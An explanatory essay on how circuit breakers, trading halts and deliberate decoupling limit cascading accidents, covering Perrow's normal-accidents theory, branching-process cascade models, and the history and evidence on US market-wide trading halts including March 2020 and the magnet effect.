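# Circuit breakers, trading halts and deliberate decoupling: how well they limit large accidents, and which could work for AI-dependent systems

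## How disconnecting parts of a system limits the size of an accident

A circuit breaker is a rule or device that automatically stops or disconnects activity when a measured quantity crosses a set threshold. A household breaker cuts power to a circuit that draws too much current, which helps prevent a fire. Markets, power grids and computer services have their own versions. A trading halt temporarily suspends trading in a single security or a whole market after a sharp price move. A price band prevents a security from trading outside a set range around a recent reference price. Load shedding cuts off some electricity users so that supply and demand balance for the rest. Islanding splits a power grid into separate parts that each balance their own supply and demand. A rate limit caps how many actions a user, program or group may take in a given time.

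Circuit breakers, trading halts and deliberate decoupling all give up something useful immediately (trades, electricity, service) to stop a failure from spreading. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how failures spread in the system, how bad the worst ones get, and whether the breaker can act in time. Speed is the most urgent concern for systems that run on AI, because they can act faster than people can respond.

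### Why some failures outrun the people in charge

The usual starting point is the work of Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist who began thinking about accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984, later edition 1999) analyzes accidents using two properties of systems, tight coupling and complex interaction.

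Coupling means how quickly and surely a failure in one part of a system disturbs another part. In a tightly coupled system, according to Perrow, processes cannot wait until someone attends to them, steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and supplies, equipment and staff have little slack. Designers therefore have to build in buffers and substitutes beforehand, because people will not have time to improvise them during a failure, as they often can in a loosely coupled system.

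Complex interaction means that parts affect one another outside the expected sequence, in ways that operators cannot see or cannot quickly understand. Three Mile Island had both properties. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow counted four failures there, three of which had happened before and one of which was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Over half of the core melted.

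A system with only one of these properties is easier to manage. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled, and its failure may be impossible to stop, but everyone understands what is happening. Having both properties is more dangerous because people need longer to understand a failure in a complex system, and tight coupling gives them less time to do so. The result is a cascade, a series of failures in which each one causes more. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the system's own properties, though he thought they were rare.

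He also saw an organisational conflict. Tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre, where people can see the whole system, but only the operators close to an unfamiliar failure can work out what it is. An automatic breaker partly resolves this conflict. People decide in advance, when they have time to think, and a device acts locally and immediately without anyone having to understand the failure first. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) similarly point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a shipbuilder need not predict every cause of sinking to provide lifeboats.

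These three MIT engineers think Perrow was too pessimistic. He concluded that society should abandon or drastically redesign some tightly coupled, complex systems. They reply that he reached this view because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity, while decoupling does not have to. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided it into sectors and flight phases with few, controlled handovers, and because the space between aircraft leaves time to correct a controller's mistake. The two sides mostly agree on decoupling. Perrow accepted the point about air traffic control, and his *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) recommended building systems out of modules so that a failure in one stays there.

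In the same paper, Dulac and colleagues rank protection systems, together with redundancy, among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety, and prefer to remove the hazard. This counts against breakers, which are protection systems. They leave parts tightly coupled in normal operation for efficiency, and disconnect them only when trouble appears. They therefore have to detect the trouble and work when needed, unlike permanent separation, such as the distance air traffic control always keeps between aircraft.

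Some writers have applied Perrow's framework to AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports Maas's argument that AI systems are prone to normal accidents, partly because they are opaque and interact so fast. It lists limits on their autonomy and speed among the remedies.

### The simplest model of a cascade

Weakening the links between parts of a system can greatly reduce the size of an accident. Suppose each failure causes *m* further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to an average of *m* failures in the next round, *m*² in the round after that, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected total number of failures, including the first, is 1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1/(1 − *m*). Cutting *m* by about a sixth, from 0.95 to 0.8, reduces this total from 20 to 5.

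Mathematicians call this a branching process, and power engineers use it to model blackouts. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014), in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes*, treat each power-line outage as causing a random number of further outages. They assume that this number follows a Poisson distribution, since each of the many possible next outages is unlikely and roughly independent of the others. Under that assumption, lowering *m*, the average number of further failures each failure causes, reduces the chance of a large cascade much faster than it reduces the average cascade size. The chance that one failure grows into more than 100 is about 1 in 25 at *m* = 0.95 and about 1 in 700 at *m* = 0.8.

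The formula no longer applies above *m* = 1. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) reports that when *m* is at or below 1, larger cascades are steadily rarer, and their frequency eventually falls exponentially with size. Above 1, cascades fall into two clusters, small ones that stop early and huge ones that spread through most of the system. A breaker that lowers *m* from 1.05 to 0.95 therefore removes the cluster of huge cascades, while one that lowers it from 0.8 to 0.7 only makes large cascades rarer.

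The formula also extends to several types of failure. *Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes* (2026) gives the exact expected total when failures of one type can cause failures of another. Suppose two systems, A and B, each have an internal *m* of 0.8. A failure that starts in A and stays there leads to an average of 5 failures, including the first. Suppose each failure in A also causes an average of 0.4 failures in B, while failures in B cause none in A. The 5 failures in A then set off 2 in B, and each of those grows to 5, so the total is 15 even though neither system has become less stable by itself. Cutting the link between them brings the total back to 5 without any improvement to A or B.

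Qi and colleagues say that a branching process represents none of the physics of a blackout. Assuming a constant *m* is also too optimistic. In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data*, Dobson (2018) took 10,942 automatic line outages that one North American utility recorded over 14 years and grouped them by time into 6,687 cascades. Each cascade had one or more "generations" of outages close together. Most cascades stopped after one generation, but the longer a cascade had lasted, the more likely it was to continue. The curve he fitted implies a chance of about 17% that the first generation leads to another, about 38% for the second and about 52% for the third. Early disconnection therefore helps more than the simple formula suggests, because a cascade left alone becomes harder to stop.

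### Making accidents rarer and capping their size

Insurers commonly plot the sizes of accidents on an exceedance curve, which shows how often a loss of at least a given size occurs. Engineers who count deaths instead of money call it an FN curve, as in TU Delft's *Risk Curve*. The tail is the far end of the curve, where losses are very large and very rare. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), from the Casualty Actuarial Society, works through an invented example in which at most one hurricane strikes a year.

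| Hurricane category | Loss | Chance per year | Chance per year of a loss at least this large | Share of average yearly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15,000,000 | 0.3% | 0.30% | 45,000 |
| 4 | 8,000,000 | 0.6% | 0.90% | 48,000 |
| 3 | 5,000,000 | 1.1% | 1.99% | 55,000 |
| 2 | 3,000,000 | 3.0% | 4.93% | 90,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 4.0% | 8.73% | 40,000 |

The average yearly loss is 278,000. Halving the chance of category 1 and 2 storms, if that were possible, would reduce this average by 65,000, or 23%, but the 15 million loss would remain just as likely. Limiting the loss from any storm to 5 million, perhaps through stronger buildings, would reduce the average by less: 48,000, or 17%. There would be just as many storms, but the two largest losses in the table would no longer occur.

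This second approach, capping the tail, makes losses above some size impossible or much rarer, rather than making all accidents rarer. *Normal Accidents* mentions an early example, the nineteenth-century DuPont powder works on the Brandywine river in Delaware, where the walls on the river side were deliberately weak. The frequent explosions blew out over the water and spared the neighbouring powder sheds.

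Cascade losses can have a much heavier tail than those in the hurricane table. If losses follow a Pareto law with exponent 1.2 and a minimum of 1, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is *x* to the power −1.2, so each tenfold increase in size makes losses about 16 times rarer. Half of all losses are below 1.8, but a few enormous ones raise the mean to 1.2/0.2 = 6. A breaker that caps every loss at 1,000 would affect only about 1 accident in 4,000, but it would lower the mean to 1 + (1 − 1,000^−0.2)/0.2, or about 4.74, a cut of 21%.

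That saving disappears if the breaker also makes accidents about 26% more frequent. The expected loss per year is then back where it started, since 4.74 × 1.265 is about 6. If there were ten accidents a year before the breaker was added, losses above 100 would now happen about once in 20 years instead of once in 25. Losses above 1,000, which used to happen about once in 400 years, would no longer happen. A society might reasonably accept more frequent accidents to prevent losses that large, for instance because a loss of 1,000 would bankrupt the insurers or leave nobody able to help with the repairs. But it should not expect its average loss to fall.

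Breakers could quite possibly make accidents more frequent. They sometimes stop or disconnect a system when there is no need, and each false trip is itself a small accident. Safety devices can also start accidents. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke loose, blocked the coolant and partly melted the core. People also adjust their behavior to safety devices. Encyclopedia.com's entry on *Normal Accidents* gives the example of truck drivers who drive faster when they believe their brakes are safer. Traders or grid operators who trust a breaker might take more risks in the same way.

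The 21% also depends heavily on the exponent. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) fitted the number of lines lost per cascade with a Zipf law, the discrete version of the Pareto. Its parameter of 2.56 corresponds to a Pareto exponent of about 1.56, at which a cap at 1,000 lowers the mean by only a little over 1%. Lines lost are a poor measure of harm to customers, so this figure should not be used to draw conclusions about grids. It does show that the reduction in average loss is enough to justify a cap only when the tail is very heavy. For lighter tails, the case for a cap has to rest on the largest losses being worse than their size suggests.

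### What a breaker consists of, and how long it has

Any breaker, in a market, a grid or a piece of software, has five parts, and each can be wrong independently of the others.

- The quantity it measures, such as current, price, grid frequency or requests per second. A quantity that lags behind the trouble, or that looks normal during it, makes the rest of the design useless.
- The threshold. If it is too low the breaker makes false trips, and if it is too high the breaker acts when most of the damage is done.
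- The action: stop everything, slow it down, or cut one link. Disconnecting one part can push its load onto the others.
- The scope, meaning which users, securities, lines or programs the action covers. A narrow scope lets the trouble go round, and a wide one shuts down parts that were healthy.
- The restart rule. Reconnecting everything at once can bring back the overload that tripped the breaker, and a rule that waits for a person can turn a stop of seconds into one of hours.

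How much a breaker can save is mostly a matter of time. If damage builds up at a steady rate, then

damage before the stop = rate of damage × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act).

Suppose a fault does 10 units of damage a second, and a system takes 2 seconds to detect it and 3 seconds to act after a decision. If a person needs a minute to decide, the fault does 10 × 65 = 650 units of damage. If a fixed rule triggers the decision in a tenth of a second, it does 51. Each second saved prevents 10 units of damage, so an operator can compare the value of faster detection with its price.

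Cascades often speed up as they spread. If each failure causes more than one other, the damage grows exponentially with the delay before disconnection. The table compares damage that grows steadily with damage that starts at 1 unit and doubles every 10 seconds.

| Who decides | Total delay | Steady damage, 10 units a second | Damage doubling every 10 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed rule | 5.1 seconds | 51 | 1.4 |
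| A person at the desk | 65 seconds | 650 | about 90 |
| A person who needs five minutes | 305 seconds | 3,050 | about 1.5 billion |

No real system has 1.5 billion units to lose, so the failures would stop growing only when nothing was left to break. A decision that took five minutes would therefore come too late to limit the accident. The damage depends on how many times the failures double during the delay.

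If a breaker is triggered when damage reaches some threshold, and deciding and acting take a further time *d*, the final damage is the threshold multiplied by 2 to the power *d*/*T*, where *T* is the doubling time. Halving the threshold therefore reduces the damage as much as responding one doubling time sooner, but it causes more false trips. Slowing the growth of damage also helps. If the doubling time in the table rises from 10 seconds to 20, the person who needs five minutes to respond faces about 39,000 units instead of 1.5 billion. A rate limit can have this effect. Because it is always on, it doesn't need to detect anything, and it may give a slower safeguard, even a human one, enough time to be of some use.

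### Why success is hard to prove

Nobody can observe the accident that would have happened without a breaker, so it is hard to judge how much the breaker helped. If prices recover after an exchange halts trading, the halt may have ended a panic, or the panic may have been ending anyway. We can't rerun March 2020 without its market-wide trading halts to find out. Failures are just as ambiguous. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, load shedding operated but the grid still collapsed. This shows that load shedding was not enough that day, but it is hardly any evidence about the days when it was enough.

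Perrow noticed the same gap in accident investigations. Investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame A and B, he wrote in *Accidents, Normal*, but no one looks at the plants that had A and B and no accident. His own example of a catastrophe that did not happen is the year 2000 computer bug. He thought widespread repairs had "apparently" saved the world from it, but he also noted that the failures that did occur stayed isolated, so the world was less tightly coupled than many had believed. Either explanation could account for the lack of a catastrophe, and the outcome alone doesn't show which is right. Luck can also prevent a catastrophe. After the Bhopal chemical disaster, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None led to a comparable disaster, because the other conditions, such as people living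 close by without warning, were absent.

Dulac and colleagues want safety measured by accident rates for a given activity over a common operating time. Some researchers on "high reliability organizations" have instead defined their subject by counting the disasters that could have happened and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation passes this test, since one can imagine a disaster in every second of operation. Judging a breaker by accident rates requires the rate with it and the rate without it, and there are roughly three ways to get both.

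The most convincing evidence that a breaker works comes from comparing similar securities, grid regions or services over the same period, some with the breaker and some without. But people install breakers where they expect problems, so the two groups may differ from the start. Conditions such as weather can also have a larger effect than the breaker. In Dobson's outage data, 3.7% of cascades during storms ran to ten or more generations, against 0.4% at other times, so a study that compared stormy regions with calm ones would find a ninefold difference even if the breaker had no effect. And if a halt in one place drives activity to another, the comparison group no longer shows what would have happened without the breaker.

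Simulation avoids these problems because an engineer can run the same disturbance with the breaker on and off, as often as needed. But the results are only as good as the model, which may leave out an unexpected interaction that would matter in a real accident. The remaining option is to compare nearly identical events on either side of a threshold, such as a price fall that just triggered a trading halt and another that fell just short. These comparisons come closest to a natural experiment, but there are few of them, and they are most informative about moderate events near the threshold.

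Estimating the chance of a very large accident requires records of many accidents. Dobson calculates that about 1,000 cascades are enough to estimate the chance of a large one to within a factor of 1.5. The utility he studied recorded 6,687 cascades in 14 years, so it collects that many in a little over two years (his own figure of 1.3 years seems to count single outages as cascades). Stock market crashes are too rare to provide a sample that large. In the Pareto example, with ten accidents a year, a loss above 1,000 occurs about once in 400 years, so we should expect a decade without one whether or not there is a breaker.

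Data on small accidents, however plentiful, can't show whether a breaker limits the size of large ones. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) fits a Zipf law to groups of line outages and notes that this extrapolates to groups of any size, whereas a truncated version would set an upper limit. The two curves can look almost the same for small and medium outages. They differ only at the sizes where a limit would act, and there are almost no records of outages that large. Showing that a breaker limits the largest accidents therefore requires evidence at those sizes, which for most systems means simulated disasters and deliberate tests of the breaker under extreme load.

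## Market-wide trading halts in the United States

American stock exchanges stop trading in every share at once when the market falls far enough in one day. They adopted this rule after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. On the two worst days of the 1929 crash, it fell 12.8% and 11.7%. The rule stopped trading on five days between 1988 and March 2021, all with much smaller falls than in 1987, so most of what we know about market-wide halts comes from those days.

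### The crash of 1987 and the case for a pause

President Reagan asked a task force under the investment banker Nicholas Brady to investigate the crash. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady report, traced the first losses to bad trade figures and a tax proposal, and the speed of the crash largely to mechanical selling. Some institutions used a strategy called portfolio insurance, selling more as prices fell. They did much of this selling through index futures, contracts that trade in Chicago and follow the value of a share index. When futures became cheaper than the shares in the index, other traders bought the futures and sold the shares in New York. This lowered share prices, which led portfolio insurers to sell more. On 19 October, three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold $2.8 billion in futures. The market lost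 about $1 trillion in value during the crash, although only about 3% of all publicly traded shares changed hands.

The fall in prices then caused a payments problem. A professional trader could control $130,000 of shares through one futures contract by depositing $7,500. A fall of 22.6% on that contract is a loss of about $29,000, nearly four times the deposit, and futures traders have to pay their losses daily. Shares, futures and options had separate clearing houses, the bodies that guarantee payment between buyers and sellers, which collected money at different times. On 20 October some clearing houses paid late. Rumours spread that a clearing house or a large firm might fail, and lenders became reluctant to lend. The Federal Reserve provided cash and reassurance, and nobody defaulted. The report attributed the trouble to the complexity of the payment system rather than to actual insolvency.

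It gave three reasons for halting trading in such a crisis. A pause gives firms time to settle up and check that everyone is solvent. It also lets exchanges publish how far sell orders outnumber buy orders, which may attract buyers looking for low prices. And a halt that everyone knows about in advance discourages strategies like portfolio insurance, which depend on always being able to sell huge amounts quickly. If this last argument is right, some of the benefit comes before a crash.

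The Brady report conceded that halts can trap investors and upset their hedges, but argued that in a violent market trading stops anyway. In October 1987 the New York Stock Exchange's order system clogged, communication lines jammed, and exchanges suspended trading in options and futures without coordinating. These unplanned breaks also did harm. When traders could no longer send share orders to New York quickly, they stopped buying cheap futures and selling shares against them. Without these buyers, futures fell further below shares, and the discount pulled share prices down too. The report said halts should cover shares, futures and options together, and that planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Exchange Head Backs Panel’s Crash Analysis*, John Phelan, the head of the New York Stock Exchange,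 accepted much of the analysis but did not endorse additional circuit breakers.

### A threshold that tightened by itself

The exchanges adopted their first rule in October 1988 and have changed the thresholds three times since.

| Adopted | Falls that stop trading | Length of halt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (12% and 19% at the time) | 1 hour and 2 hours, cut by half in 1996 |
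| January 1997 | 350 and 550 points on the Dow (5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes and 1 hour |
| April 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | Up to 1 hour, up to 2 hours or the rest of the day, and the rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, and the rest of the day |

The first rule set its thresholds in points, so as share prices rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to trigger a halt. By July 1996 the 250-point threshold was only 4.5% of the Dow and the 400-point threshold was 7%, levels that nobody had chosen. The officials who proposed the rule had expected to review the thresholds every quarter, but the exchanges did not raise them until 1997, and the rising market soon undid most of the increase. Gould (1988) had warned in testimony that narrow limits would be self-defeating if they caused frequent shutdowns.

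The point-based rule stopped trading on only one day, 27 October 1997, as a financial crisis in Asia spread to American shares. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped for 30 minutes. When it resumed at 3:06, prices fell faster. At 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points, which triggered a one-hour halt. Because the market normally closed at 4:00, that ended trading for the day. The next morning the Dow fell another 2.6% by 10:06, then rallied and closed 4.7% higher.

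The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), which brought together the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, concluded that the first halt had been unnecessary. Falls as large had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. Brokers had no serious shortage of cash, and traders told the group's staff that they had mostly waited, without needing to check credit lines. Half of the S&P 500 shares traded in New York reopened within two minutes of the halt's end and all of them within 23, faster than on an ordinary morning the staff used for comparison. If the early close that followed had fallen on a day when many options expired, firms unable to adjust their hedges could have suffered severe losses. *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, added that fear of an early close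 may have sped up the fall in the last 24 minutes of trading, which would be an instance of the magnet effect.

The exchanges then moved to percentages and raised the first threshold to 10%. The new rule failed to halt trading in the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. Trading would have continued even if the fall had reached 10%, because the rule allowed no halt at that level after 2:30. The exchanges lowered the thresholds in 2012 on the evidence of that one afternoon. Their earlier increase had also been based on a single afternoon, when trading was halted unnecessarily.

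### The present rule, step by step

In March 2021 a group representing the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, described the rule and its use in detail in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group*. According to the report, a central data processor calculates the S&P 500 levels 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous close before the market opens. From 9:30 a.m. it receives a new value of the index every second. If the index falls 7%, the processor alerts the exchanges, and each exchange stops trading in the shares listed on it. This halts trading in more than 9,000 securities for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day.

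The 7% and 13% levels can each stop the market only once a day. If prices fall 7%, recover after the halt and fall 7% again, trading continues. Neither level applies from 3:25 p.m., so a fall of 15% at 3:30 would not stop trading. This exception avoids a repeat of 1997 because any halt at these levels would end by 3:40, in time for a normal close at 4:00. The 20% level applies until the close.

Options exchanges stop when the stock exchanges do. In each of the March 2020 halts, they stopped trading in about 900,000 separate option contracts, and they later cancelled about 5,000 trades that had arrived too late. Futures took longer to stop. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the main S&P 500 futures trade, did not subscribe to the data feed that announces a halt. Its staff heard the announcement on a conference call and halted the contracts by hand about a minute later. Some 4,400 futures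 and related options contracts traded in the meantime. A minute is short compared with a 15-minute halt, but it is long enough for automated traders to respond to one market's closure by selling in the other.

During a halt the exchanges accept and cancel orders but do not match them. Each share reopens with an auction on its listing exchange, which uses the waiting orders to set a single opening price. Other exchanges wait for that auction before they resume trading in the share, so the market restarts share by share. Since October 2020 futures have reopened five minutes before shares, which gives traders a price to go by when they enter their orders.

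### The four halts of March 2020

The current rule first halted trading in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. All four halts came at the 7% level. The table shows each fall from the previous day's close.

| Date | Time of trigger | Fall at trigger | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 7% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
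| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 7% | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 7% | 9.8% | 5.2% |

Three of the halts began within six minutes of the market's opening. The one on 16 March began one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 shares had held their opening auctions. It mainly delayed the start of trading by 15 minutes and did little to interrupt a panic on the exchange floor.

The halt on 9 March, by contrast, came later than it should have. Connault (2020), writing for IEX, a competitor of the New York Stock Exchange, found that the S&P 500 had in effect already fallen 7% when the market opened. But the official index uses the previous day's closing price for any share that has not yet traded, and the New York Stock Exchange's partly manual auctions opened many shares late. By 9:30:03, only 200 of the 369 index companies listed there had traded. The index was then down 5.6%,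 and it took another four minutes to show the 7% fall. This lag is greatest just after the opening, when three of the four halts took place.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market "without causing harm". It compared the four days with halts to January 2020 and to the other turbulent days between 24 February and 1 May. Quoted prices were more volatile than usual before the halts, but after reopening their volatility fell to roughly that of the other turbulent days. On the three days with early halts, opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as opening auctions had in January. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The five most active trading firms usually took a larger part in the reopening auctions than in the opening ones, so an orderly restart depended heavily on a few firms'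 willingness to trade.

The exchanges were judging a rule that they had written and operated themselves. Their advisers came from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu, all large participants in those markets. The bigger problem with the comparison is that spreads, the gaps between dealers' buying and selling prices, are normally wide just after the market opens and narrow later in the morning, as the President's Working Group on Financial Markets noted in its 1997 study. So some of the calm after the three early halts would probably have come without them.

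The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' industry body, also reached a favourable verdict. Its press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, announced a study by its own researchers, who examined trades and quotes for companies near the bottom of the S&P 500 and others just outside it. They found that, on average, share returns stabilised after the halts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Dealers, however, were more reluctant to offer trades after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single share. The effects were much the same inside and outside the index. But trading had stopped in all of these shares, so comparing the two groups can show whether index membership matters but not what would have happened without a halt.

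*Difference-in-differences* deals with that problem by measuring the change from before to after an event and subtracting the change over the same period in a group that the event did not affect. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* applied this method to detailed trading records from March 2020 and found that the halts raised volatility and widened spreads immediately after reopening. They also increased trading, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The paper concluded that, overall, the halts helped to stabilise the market, although they made trading conditions worse at first.

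These results are compatible, because a market can be rougher in the first minutes after a halt than it would have been without one, yet calmer than it was before the halt. The extra buying also fits the MWCB Working Group's finding that single shares that hit their own price limits soon after reopening were mostly rising. The weak point of any such study is its comparison group, because a market-wide halt stops every American share. The comparison has to come from other days or other markets, and few days resembled those of March 2020. Between the introduction of limits on single shares in the early 2010s and March 2021, only one day came close to triggering a halt without doing so, which is too little to compare with. The S&P 500 fell at least 6% on five days in that period. Four of them had halts, and the fifth was 11 March 2020, when the index fell 6.07% at its worst.

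Government policy makes the effect of the halts even harder to judge. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates nearly to zero on 15 March, and the market had its worst day of the month on the 16th. On the 17th, the Fed announced support for short-term lending, the White House backed payments to households, and the market rose 6%. These announcements could easily have affected the market more than a 15-minute pause did.

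### What a halt can cap

The halts did not cap the fall in prices. On all four days the index went on to fall at least a percentage point past the 7% threshold, and on three of them it closed down more than 7%. On 16 March it came within a percentage point of the 13% threshold. Laura Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, a review for an MIT finance centre, pointed out that the market had lost about a third of its value from its peak without ever falling 13% in one day. Each day's thresholds are measured from the previous day's close, and a 20% fall ends trading only for that day. The rules would therefore allow a market to fall 20% on three successive days, losing 49% of its value (1 − 0.8³).

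A firm cap on such losses would make little sense. If a pandemic has made companies worth 30% less, a rule that stops their shares from falling more than 20% leaves the price wrong and prevents people from selling. The designers of the halts accepted this, and Kodres writes that nobody expected a time-out to change the direction of prices. But a halt might prevent an overshoot, in which prices fall further than the news warrants because frightened people sell and potential buyers stay away. In most theoretical models that compare halts with uninterrupted trading, halts do harm because prices cannot take in new information. Halts do better in models where some traders know more than others. The extra purchases of hard-hit shares in March 2020 are the best evidence that a pause can bring in buyers, though they don't show how much further prices would have fallen without one.

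A stronger argument for halts concerns the other danger of 1987, that unpaid losses at one firm would bring down the next. A short delay may limit the size of this kind of accident, because a firm that is solvent but short of cash can pay if it has time to move the money. Kodres notes that a halt lets the futures clearing house check whether its members can pay what they owe and demand extra payments before losses grow. If that prevents a default, it can also prevent the defaults that would have followed. In exceedance-curve terms, the market can still lose 20% in a day, but such a day is less likely to end with a failed clearing house.

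This benefit is plausible but nearly untested. The published findings on March 2020 concern prices, spreads and trading volumes, which provide little evidence about missed payments. The 1997 halt didn't test the benefit either, because nobody's credit was in doubt that day. By then the authorities had shortened the time allowed for share payments, strengthened clearing houses' reserves and linked the accounts of different clearing houses, so a halt was no longer the only protection against a repeat of 20 October 1987.

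The length of the halt, which has shrunk from an hour to 15 minutes, deserves more attention than it has had. When the exchanges first shortened it in 1996, they argued that technology had made it easier to handle large imbalances of orders. Computers have become much faster since, and Connault remarks that they do not need 15 minutes to run an auction. He found signs that people used the halt of 9 March, such as traders suddenly cancelling large batches of orders when nothing else was happening in the market. Checking a borrower's credit or arranging a loan may also still depend on people, who have not sped up as computers have. If the main purpose of a halt is to prevent defaults, its length should depend much more on how long it takes to find the money than on how long it takes to match orders.

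### Trading outside the protected hours

Market-wide halts apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., but shares and funds also trade earlier in the morning, and futures trade through most of the night. Connault found that on 9 March 2020 SPY, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500, was down more than 7% by about 9:10 a.m. No market-wide halt was possible for another 20 minutes. On 16 March, SPY's price moved over a range of about 10% before the official opening.

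Futures have their own overnight price limit, below which nobody may trade. In March 2020 the limit was 5%, and the main S&P 500 contract reached it before three of the four halts. Trading could continue at or above the limit, but the price could fall no further, so investors lost their best guide to how far shares would drop at the opening. The Chicago exchange widened the overnight limit to 7% in October 2020, to match the first threshold for shares, and added a narrower moving limit of 3.5%. These limits apply only to futures, so a fund holding the same shares can fall further before the opening.

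Longer trading hours would widen this gap unless the halt rule changed with them. Extending the present rule into the night would not be simple, because the official index is calculated only between 9:30 a.m. and 4:20 p.m. and is unreliable when few of its shares have traded, as it was on the morning of 9 March. The obvious substitute is the price of a future or a fund that trades at night, but the MWCB Working Group rejected this for daytime use because a burst of orders can throw the price of a single product far off. On 21 December 2020 SPY jumped 3.7%, from about $365 to $378.46, and fell back to $367.50, all in less than a second. A similar drop at a bad moment could halt the whole market by mistake. A rule could ignore jumps that last only a few seconds, but it would then react that much later to a real fall.

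Market-wide halts are not available before 9:30 a.m. This would matter most on the morning after a 20% fall, which closes the market for the rest of the day. Until 2020 the exchanges had different plans for reopening the next day. In March 2020 they agreed to treat it like any other morning, so an exchange with an early session would start trading at its usual early hour. Investors who had decided overnight to sell could then do so before 9:30, with no market-wide halt to stop them.

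## Whether the prospect of a halt makes prices fall faster

Traders know in advance how far the market must fall to trigger a halt, and they can see when it is getting close. Anyone who fears being unable to sell during the halt has a reason to sell before it, and each sale brings the market nearer the threshold. When the expectation of a halt makes prices move faster towards the threshold, this is called the magnet effect. The SEC's staff suspected it in the last minutes of trading on 27 October 1997. If the effect is strong, a market circuit breaker causes some of its own halts, and its benefits in the worst crashes have to outweigh the harm from those extra halts.

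### Why someone would sell before the threshold

Suppose an investor has to raise cash by the end of the day, and the index is a little above the level that triggers a halt. Selling everything at once would cost her 0.5% of the shares' value, because a large order pushes the price down. Spreading the sale over the afternoon would cost almost nothing, but if a halt left her without the cash, she would pay 3% in emergency borrowing and penalties. She therefore does better to sell at once if the chance of a halt is above one in six (0.5/3). Her sale lowers the price, which raises the chance of a halt and may lead the next investor to sell at once too. This can happen without any panic, since a trading program that did the same calculation would sell at the same moment.

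Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, a finance professor, formalized the argument in 1994 in a model with two trading periods and traders who need to trade but have no special information about the shares. Jian, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that these traders split their orders over time if there is no halt rule, but bring them forward if there is one and the price is near the limit. There are then too few buyers for the orders, so prices swing further and a halt becomes more likely.

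Subrahmanyam took the need to trade as given, but Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived it from a disagreement between two groups of investors. In their main example, rational investors own 90% of the wealth, and pessimists, who expect the shares to grow about 2 percentage points less over the day, own the rest. The rational investors borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares, and adjust their holdings continuously. If the market falls 5%, it closes for the rest of the day.

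Investors can't change their holdings during a halt, so one who has borrowed might lose everything before trading resumes. When the halt begins, the optimists therefore hold only the shares they can buy with their own money. The pessimists have to put all their money into shares too, so the price must fall far enough to make them willing. The pessimists set the price at that point, even though they own only a tenth of the wealth. The optimists expect this, so they start selling before the price reaches the threshold. The extra volatility is greater when there are few pessimists, because the ordinary price is then further above what a pessimist would pay.

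Chen and colleagues put the underlying volatility, roughly the typical size of a day's move, at 3%. Without a halt rule, the share price's volatility never rises much above that. With the rule, it reaches 6% at the threshold a quarter of the way through the day, and 4.5% three quarters of the way through. The effect weakens during the day because being unable to trade for one hour is less dangerous than for five. By the same logic, a 15-minute pause should pull prices toward the threshold much less than an early close does.

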